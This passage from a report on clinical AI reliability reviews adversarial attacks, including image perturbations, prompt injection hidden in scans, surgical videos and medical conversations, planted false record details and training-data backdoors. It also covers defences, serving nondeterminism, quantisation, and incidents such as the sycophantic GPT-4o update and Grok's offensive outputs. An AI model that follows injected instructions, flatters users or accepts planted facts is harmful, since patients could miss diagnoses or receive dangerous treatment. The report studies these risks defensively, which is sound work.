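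The objection also matters less to a hospital than to a developer. A hospital needs to know about its own prompt template and the model it is running, which may be well behind the latest release. The Dutch hospital described earlier was still drafting replies with GPT-4 in 2024, more than a year after that model's release. These results describe a current risk for any clinic still using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A clinic that has moved to a newer model needs to run a paired test on that model before assuming the risk has gone.

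## Deliberate tampering with images, records and text

Unlike a patient who misspells a word, someone who tampers with an input is trying to change the output, and can try many alterations and keep the one that works. The altered input, called an *adversarial input*, still looks normal to people.

Accidental changes move a score towards the threshold only about half the time. An attacker pushes every score towards the threshold and can stop just past it, so a very small alteration may be enough to change the output.

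Attackers can also choose which cases to alter, which can hide the damage in average accuracy. Suppose a system reads 20,000 scans a year with 95% accuracy, and someone alters the scans of 40 patients so that the system misreads every one it would have read correctly. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, and a year's figure could easily differ by 0.3 points through chance.

### Altered images

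*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson and Kohane, 2018) describes successful attacks on classifiers in three clinical fields, both with and without access to a model's internals. *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* (Carne) reports that Finlayson's team, in a 2019 article in *Science*, made an algorithm diagnose benign moles as malignant with 100% confidence. High confidence therefore does not guarantee that the input is genuine.

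Later work found that the alterations can be tiny. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites an analysis in which changes of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is one brightness step, as in the earlier 10,000-pixel example.

An attacker can use the same alteration on many images. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a single pattern of faint noise to 7,180 small squares of tissue images from 50 patients with bowel cancer. They tested it on seven foundation models, large general models that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. A simple classifier then uses the features to name one of nine tissue types. The researchers tuned the pattern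 on 900 other images, using one model, UNI2-h, so that the features of an altered image differed as much as possible from those of the original. This took about 13 minutes. They then tried the same pattern on the other models.

| Model | Used to build the pattern? | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Yes | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | No | 97.23% | 25.52% |
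| Prov-Gigapath | No | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, which fits the earlier explanation that tampering works by coordinating changes across pixels. When the researchers tuned a separate pattern to each square, accuracy on those squares fell to zero, compared with about one in nine for guessing among the nine types. The same patterns barely affected squares they weren't made for, where accuracy stayed at 95%.

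Naming a tissue type is not the same as making a diagnosis, and the effect on whole slides was smaller. The researchers attacked SlideChat, a system that answers questions about entire slides, with a pattern built using its own image model. Its accuracy in predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which helps determine treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Across all the slide tasks, accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. SlideChat was wrong almost half the time even on clean slides, so it is not ready for clinical use.

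The alteration may also be easier to see than "imperceptible" suggests. The pattern could change a pixel by up to 20 brightness levels, and Wang and colleagues describe the changes as clearly visible on a second set of images. An attacker can make changes harder to notice by imitating flaws that clinicians expect. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) presents an attack that amplifies speckle, the grain normally present in ultrasound images, around the edge of a nodule.

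### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

The draft-reply system described earlier combines the hospital's instructions and the patient's message in one sequence of tokens. Language models cannot reliably keep the two apart, so the model may follow a sentence in the message that is phrased as an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. The injected text can come from a patient, a referral letter or a web page that the system retrieves, and it can also be inside an image.

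Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested it on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included scans, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. The researchers added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the prompt, in the image itself or in a preceding image. Across 594 attacks, the models missed many more cancers than they had without the instruction:

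| Model | Cancers missed, normal input | Cancers missed, with hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Printing the instruction in faint or tiny letters made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint letters partly protected the Claude models, probably because those models could not read them as well. All 18 patients had cancer, so the experiment could not show whether injected text also produces false alarms.

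In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 short surgical videos and asked questions such as whether a needle was still inside the patient or whether there was any bleeding. They then placed a false status line in the corner of the picture. When the line was present throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high. Putting the line in only the first frame lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy by 21 points. On ten clips without bleeding, adding a false report that the system had detected bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

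A surgical team might notice an odd caption, so the researchers also disguised the text as a routine equipment readout. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding fell from 80% to 50%, as much as with the obvious caption. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 93%, or two wrong answers in 30. These captions were false reports rather than commands, and a person who trusted the device might believe them too. The study had no surgeons judge the altered clips, so it cannot show how much worse the models were than people.

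Injected text can also corrupt text-only medical advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Half contained injected text promoting an unsuitable treatment, sometimes backed by invented research. The models recommended the treatment in 102 of 108 altered conversations and in 4 of 108 unaltered ones. In 75 of the altered conversations, they still recommended the unsuitable treatment two turns later, after a question about safety.

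In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested one scenario on larger models. The injected text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. With so few runs, five out of five is compatible with the attack's true success rate being as low as about 48%, which would still be alarming for this drug.

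### False details in the record

An attacker can also plant a false fact without changing the instructions. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short, physician-checked cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. The models produced 5,400 answers, and the rate at which they elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real ranged from 50% to 82%.

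A warning in the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. These rates don't measure how often harmful flips occur, because elaborating on an invented test is an error that doesn't always change the treatment.

A larger study by Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in realistic discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts. In one note, the researchers had inserted advice to "drink cold milk" for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026).

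A plausible false value is harder to detect than an invented disease. If someone changes a potassium result from a normal 4.1 to a dangerous 6.8, an AI system that raises an alarm is working correctly, as a good doctor would be. Exposing the fraud requires comparing the value with the laboratory's own copy of the result, because testing the model won't reveal it.

### Backdoors

The attacks described so far alter an input after the model is trained. A *backdoor* starts earlier, in the training data. Suppose an employee who contributes X-rays to a training set adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some images that show tumours and labels those images healthy. The model learns to treat the mark as a sign of health. It reads ordinary X-rays correctly and passes its tests, but anyone who later adds the mark to an X-ray can make it miss a tumour.

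Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to poison a model, regardless of the size of the training set. In a set of a million images, 250 would be 0.025%. With no real cases to measure, Abtahi estimated from an analysis of how hospitals work that discovery would commonly take 6 to 12 months.

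Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

### Checking where an input came from

The most direct defence against an altered file is to check that the scanner produced it. The scanner can compute a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file, and sign it with a secret key. Before scoring the image, the AI system recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so this check works however cleverly the attacker chose the alteration. Harmless compression or resizing also changes the hash, so the hospital has to sign each legitimate version.

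A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the scanner signed the file. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could, in principle, build a pattern into the glass of a slide. They propose rescanning the slide whenever a detector flags an image. If the new scan passes, the alteration probably happened in storage or transmission. If it fails, staff scan a clean reference slide. A second failure points to a compromised scanner, while a pass points to contamination of the patient's slide.

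Hospitals also receive many images from outside. Clusmann and colleagues note that external imaging providers may send them on unprotected discs, leaving the hospital with no signature to check. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the provenance of retrieved documents and isolating their content. According to the paper, instructions hidden in web pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

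### Cleaning text and exposing what is hidden

Text can contain characters that take up no space on the screen. If someone inserts one into "dizzy", the clinician still sees "dizzy", but the tokenizer may split the word as if it were misspelled. Software can normalise the text by converting different encodings of the same character to one standard form. It can also list the invisible characters and show the clinician the text as the model receives it. Deleting every invisible character would be a mistake because some languages, including Persian, use them legitimately.

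These steps expose disguised text but don't stop an instruction written in ordinary words. Clusmann and colleagues name hidden characters as a possible disguise but tested only plain text and text in images. For video, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each frame for embedded text before the model receives it. They did not test this, and a filter would have to tell false readouts from the genuine ones that surgical equipment displays.

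### Feature squeezing, step by step

*Feature squeezing* looks for outputs that depend on suspiciously fine detail. The software makes a simplified copy of the input, runs the model on both versions and flags the case if the two outputs differ greatly.

An attacker can alter a photograph of a malignant mole so that a classifier calls it benign. For example, if four neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100, 102, 101 and 101, the attacker might add 4 to the first and third and subtract 4 from the others, giving 104, 98, 105 and 97. Software that simplifies the photograph by replacing each group of four pixels with its average removes this alteration, because the average is 101 both before and after the tampering. The outline of the mole survives because it is many pixels wide.

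The classifier might then give these invented but typical results:

| Photograph | Probability of cancer, full detail | Probability of cancer, simplified copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 93% | 88% | 5 points |
| Tampered | 4% | 78% | 74 points |

To set the alarm threshold, the clinic runs the same comparison on photographs it knows to be genuine. If only 5% of them show a difference of more than 20 points, it could set the threshold at 20. The tampered photograph far exceeds this, so a person examines it. At 200 genuine photographs a day, the clinic would also have about 10 false alarms to check. An untouched photograph can set off the alarm if the diagnosis depends on fine texture, so an alarm does not establish which output is right.

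Wang and colleagues tested a related defence that replaces the model's input image with a blurred copy. Blurring largely restored accuracy, but they judged the loss of detail clinically unacceptable. Feature squeezing partly avoids this problem because the clinician and the model still use the sharp image, and the blurred one is only for comparison. False alarms would probably still be frequent in pathology, where much of the evidence is in small structures such as cell nuclei.

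### Attackers who know the detector

The main objection to such detectors is that an attacker can search for an alteration that also evades them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods by designing attacks against each one. The objection still holds in 2026, since Wang and colleagues got past their own blurring defence with a pattern that survives blurring, and accuracy fell substantially in all seven models.

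Feature squeezing is somewhat harder to defeat than blurring alone, because the sharp and blurred images must both produce the wrong answer, with scores close enough to avoid an alarm. The attacker may have to alter the image more visibly, but the attack is still possible.

Attacks on medical images have adapted in a similar way. According to *LatAtk*, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that tampered medical images were easy to detect because the alterations spread far outside the diseased area. *LatAtk* presents an attack that concentrates on the diseased area.

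Wang and colleagues also trained a network to recognise their patterns. The larger of two versions caught 99.78% of altered images and passed 99.52% of clean ones. If 10 images in 100,000 were altered, it would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 480 clean images, so only about 2% of the flagged images would actually be altered. These rates are for the type of pattern it was trained on, and an attacker who knew about the network could look for another type.

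Some defences make models more vulnerable to attack. When the same researchers added "robustness tokens", extra trained inputs meant to stabilise a model, to Prov-Gigapath, its accuracy under attack fell from 48.7% to 9.96%. Randomised smoothing, which averages the outputs for many noisy copies of an input, can offer a mathematical guarantee, but only against alterations up to a stated size.

Clusmann and colleagues tested two defences against hidden instructions. They told the models to behave ethically and, separately, had a second copy of each model look for malicious content. Neither defence helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

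### How likely such attacks are in hospitals

The clearest motive for tampering is money. Finlayson and Kohane argued that health care is unusually exposed because payments create incentives for fraud. A dishonest clinic can alter an image before submitting it to an insurer's software, so it does not have to break into any system. The insurer is the main victim, but a false diagnosis could remain in the patient's record.

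Other attackers would need more access. Clusmann and colleagues list criminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors, and note that a malicious browser extension could alter a prompt on its way to the model. To change a surgical video, an attacker would have to intercept it between the camera equipment and the model. Someone with that much access may prefer ransomware, which makes money more directly, and an insider who can alter a scan may find it easier to alter the written report. Prompt injection requires less access, because a patient can already send text to a system that drafts replies. The patient might want a particular prescription or an earlier appointment.

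Carne reports that in 2019 Finlayson's team knew of no advanced adversarial attack in health care. Abtahi describes his eight scenarios as projections, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence exists on how common prompt injection is. Two hospital incidents from 2026 involved data leaks, not tampering with a model's input. At Johns Hopkins, a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool, and the hospital alerted 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). At Loma Linda, a file reached an outside AI platform by mistake during a research study (Becker's Hospital Review, *Loma Linda University Health reports AI platform data exposure*).

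The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that keeps no trustworthy copy of the original input would struggle to discover that someone had changed it. It is also not evidence that attacks are common.

Researchers also disagree about how much the experiments reveal about practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classifies the tests by Clusmann and Omar as not mimicking real-world use because they involve "intentional misrepresentation". This criticism is fair when the results are presented as everyday error rates, but it goes too far when applied to security tests, since deliberate tampering always involves misrepresentation.

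*AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports that adding one wrong diagnostic word to the input accompanying images of skin lesions reduced accuracy from about 60% to nearly zero. The researchers chose each word knowing the correct diagnosis, and they call the result an upper bound on vulnerability. It does not estimate how often such attacks happen. A hospital can make its own estimate more specific by listing who can add text or images to its model's input and which additions anyone checks.

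## Output changes that come from the system while the input stays the same

A hospital could check every input and still get different advice for the same message next week, because the output also depends on the model and its serving stack. Suppliers may change either one to cut costs, answer faster or fix faults, without changing the user interface. Even without such changes, the same message can produce different outputs, because the server's arithmetic depends partly on its load.

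### The layers that can change

Eight layers can affect the draft reply to the patient who gets dizzy on new blood pressure tablets:

| Layer | What it contributes | Example of a change the clinician would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that produce the scores | The supplier retrains the model and keeps its name |
| Compression of the weights (quantisation) | The number of bits that store each weight | The supplier goes from 16 bits to 4 to save memory |
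| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the patient's message | Someone adds a limit of 100 words |
| Default settings | Temperature, maximum length, amount of reasoning | The default reasoning effort drops from high to medium |
| Memory handling | Which earlier messages and reasoning the model receives again | Software deletes the older parts of a conversation |
| Routing | Which server or model handles the request | A router sends short questions to a smaller model |
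| Compiler and kernels | The programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on a chip | An update adds the same numbers in another order |
| Hardware | The chips themselves | The supplier switches to another make |

A contract that fixes the model version may cover only the weights, leaving the supplier free to change everything else, including how it routes requests between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had failed for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was.

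### Why the order of a sum matters

Language models store most of their numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. When a server adds a very large number and a very small one, the small one can vanish in the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

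(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register beside 1e20. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 survives.

A model adds up thousands of products to compute each score, and the server can divide that sum among several processor cores. Suppose the server rounds each result to three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core adding from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, and loses the other two 4s in the same way, so the total is 1000. If two cores take two numbers each, the first gets 1000 after rounding and the second gets 8. Their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010.

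Other people's requests can affect whether the server splits the sum. To save time, servers process several requests together in a batch. A large batch has enough sums to give each core whole ones, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the server splits each sum across several cores. The same message can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

Running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which processor core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical bits every time. The lab therefore disagrees with a common explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and the numbers are added in that order. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues also fit the lab's account, because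 they varied the batch size and the type and number of GPUs, all of which can change the order of addition in a repeatable way. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can remove a repeatable cause.

### How often the variation changes an answer

Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the experiment measures variation in wording rather than in decisions.

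Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, also counted changes in the final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, sending 8 at once, then 64, then all of them. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the output text changed on 790 problems and the answer changed on 33 (2.5% of all problems). For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points across the three loads.

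The variation can be larger in models that write out their reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points on a competition mathematics exam and about 1 point on a 500-question test. The exam has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Calculating in 32 bits instead of 16 reduced the standard deviation to zero on the exam and 0.12 points on the longer test. Full 32-bit computing needs more memory, so they also built a version that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for the calculations.

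Restarting a server can change answers as well. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, put the same 2,400 public questions to two models from the company Cloudflare that pick one answer from a fixed list. The questions covered customer requests, logic and general knowledge, among other subjects. The researchers changed one thing at a time and counted flips:

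| Change | Flip rate, 9-billion-parameter model | Flip rate, 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, a serving program | 0% | 0% |
| Restart of vLLM, another serving program, in three number formats | 0% to 0.83% | 0% to 0.92% |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Another kernel for one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Another serving program | 0.25% to 0.33% | 0.54% to 0.67% |
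| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 0.88% to 2.12% | 1.04% to 1.62% |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 5.79% | 3.50% to 5.67% |

One vLLM server gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever it reran a question, but a new server with the same settings gave scores that differed by up to 0.94, compared with a margin of 0.05 between "call" and "wait" in the earlier example. A tester who measures the noise floor by rerunning cases on one server without restarting it may get zero, then mistake the effect of a routine restart for a change of model. A bug report that Blagojevich and Sunderland cite suggests one possible cause. At start-up, the software times several ways of doing a calculation and keeps the fastest, so two identical servers can end up using different ones.

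The kernel change in the table was silent even to the people running the model. A widely used software library selected one of three implementations based on which other packages it could load, and the version they used did not report which one. A technician could therefore change 10 to 14 of the 2,400 decisions by installing a package.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by writing kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The kernels were slower, however. A server with one GPU normally took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests, but it took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved one.

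Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode based on this method for SGLang, another serving program. The mode slowed responses by an average of 34%, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so outputs can repeat even at temperatures above zero.

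One request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down the others in its batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang. When one required determinism, the whole batch went through slower kernels, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape and discards everything from the first mismatch onwards. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size so that the server can keep using fast standard kernels. Determinism is also starting to reach released models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, with an overhead that its developers call minimal.

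Xin and colleagues found that results can vary with batch size even if every kernel is batch-invariant, because the server may choose different kernels for different batch sizes, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices before the server starts. Tuned for each load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The largest gaps occurred when requests arrived faster than the slower modes could process them. In two comparisons at loads each system could handle, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

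These results make repeatable output look practical, but they were reported by the system's own developers, and outputs are guaranteed to be identical only within one installation. Changing the number of GPUs can change the outputs again. A hospital that uses a model through a supplier's endpoint also depends on the supplier to turn such a mode on. Repeatable arithmetic does not prevent a misspelled word from changing the output. It is mainly useful to a hospital for testing, because with a noise floor of zero, any flip in a paired test comes from the change being tested.

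### Compressed weights

Suppliers compress weights deliberately, accepting some changed answers in return for lower costs, whereas rounding differences are an unwanted side effect. In the table above, every 4-bit version flipped more decisions than any restart or change of kernel or serving program. The 8-bit versions were closer to the noise. The smallest 8-bit effect was 21 flips, compared with 20 from restarting a 4-bit server on the same model.

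Many of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy. Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran all 31,275 of their questions on the larger model. One 4-bit version got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong, so 430 must have changed from wrong to right.

Clinical evidence on compression is weaker. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They call 8-bit compression "universally safe" because no model lost more than 1.9% of its original score on three question-answering benchmarks. They did not count flips, which a stable score can hide. The most striking loss at 4 bits was in BioMistral, a medical model, whose score on Indian medical entrance questions fell from 21.3% to 17.1%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options,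 so they are a poor measure of how much medical knowledge the compression removed.

The researchers also report that a Qwen model lost 27% of its score on emergency cases when compressed to 4 bits. They rightly call this finding preliminary, because there were only 19 such cases and the model graded its own replies. A test with 450 harmful medical requests gives firmer grounds for concern, because the same compressed model's refusal rate fell by 17.8% while its scores on the medical questions barely changed. A hospital that checks only whether a compressed model still answers exam questions could miss such a drop in refusals.

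Suppliers often summarise the effect of compression with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Felicio found that a simpler measure, total variation, predicts flips better. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If "call" goes from 60% to 40% and "wait" from 40% to 60%, it is 0.2. Across the 802 altered models, the flip rate was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, with each model in a pair measured on a different original model and text collection. KL divergence wrongly rated the model with more flips as closer to its original in 11% of the pairs, compared with 1% for total variation. A hospital can avoid estimating flips from either measure by asking the supplier for the flip rate on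 the hospital's own cases.

### Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how simultaneous faults in several layers of its system gave some Claude users worse answers for several weeks. Anthropic ran Claude on three makes of chip and sold access directly and through Amazon and Google, so a fault could affect some customers and not others.

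The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Amazon's service, the share peaked at 0.18%. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

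A wrong setting caused the second fault. From 25 August, some servers using Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to English questions could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was the hardest to find. Claude's servers calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then give different results, and the servers sometimes left that token out of the candidates. Engineers had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround,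 not knowing that it had also hidden a second defect. A shortcut for finding the top-scoring tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In the draft reply to the dizzy patient, such a fault could remove "call" and leave "wait" as the best remaining word. A wide margin between their scores would not prevent this, because the fault removed the leading token without changing its score. The symptoms also varied with the operations that ran before and after, and with whether debugging tools were on. The company confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

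Anthropic had been testing its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says these checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If misrouting cut accuracy from 90% to 50% on 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by 0.32 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of almost one point on a 1,000-question test. Privacy rules also restricted which conversations engineers could read.

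User complaints, which began in early August, revealed the problem. The company couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual level of complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change.

Engineers began correcting the routing on 4 September and finished on all platforms by 18 September. They reversed the faulty setting on 2 September and withdrew the new token-selection code from one model after another. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly slower. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use. These continuous checks matter because a test on a separate server can't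 reveal that customers' requests are going to the wrong place. Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders would need their own measurements to check this.

### Three product changes in Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the next episode, the model's weights and servers did not change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that three changes in the software around the model made it perform worse in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the model directly through the company's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

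On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the change, so it was not strictly silent. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default, and many complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

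On 26 March, engineers changed the tool so that it would delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used its tools oddly. The company believes the bug also made sessions use up customers' allowances faster. The bug lasted until 10 April.

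On 16 April, the company added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

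The memory bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and employees' own use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Each of the three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. It credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

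The company now plans to have more staff use the public version, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to more gradually release changes that might reduce quality. Engineers also had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

This episode shows that a fixed model version does not guarantee consistent results in a product built on it. A customer who tested the model through the API in late March would have found it unchanged, while colleagues using Claude Code were getting worse results from the same model. The outside tests described later in the report would also miss such changes unless they go through the product that people use.

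### Grok, GPT-4o and an early study of ChatGPT

A change to the system prompt can make a chatbot raise subjects unrelated to the question. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, published its prompts and promised stricter review. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code outside the model, which had restored old instructions and was active for about 16 hours. Because Grok's replies are public, thousands of people could compare them within hours, but patients who receive private drafts can't do the same.

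OpenAI changed the model itself when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI said new training signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the influence that kept flattery in check. The results of its standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead. It later said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

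Researchers had argued since 2023 over how to interpret changes like these. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first results, GPT-4's accuracy in recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

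Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study mistook a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the scores reflected a change in the model's usual answer. It could not do the task at either date. Many of the June programs failed only because GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around them and the researchers did not remove the marks.

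The objection explains the first figures well, but not the whole study. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with non-prime numbers included, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. A change in behaviour can also do harm even when the model's judgement is as good as before. For example, if a hospital's software looks for a bare "yes" to decide whether a patient needs a visit, and an updated model puts formatting marks around the word, the software may fail to book the visit.

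## Why clinicians and patients do not notice

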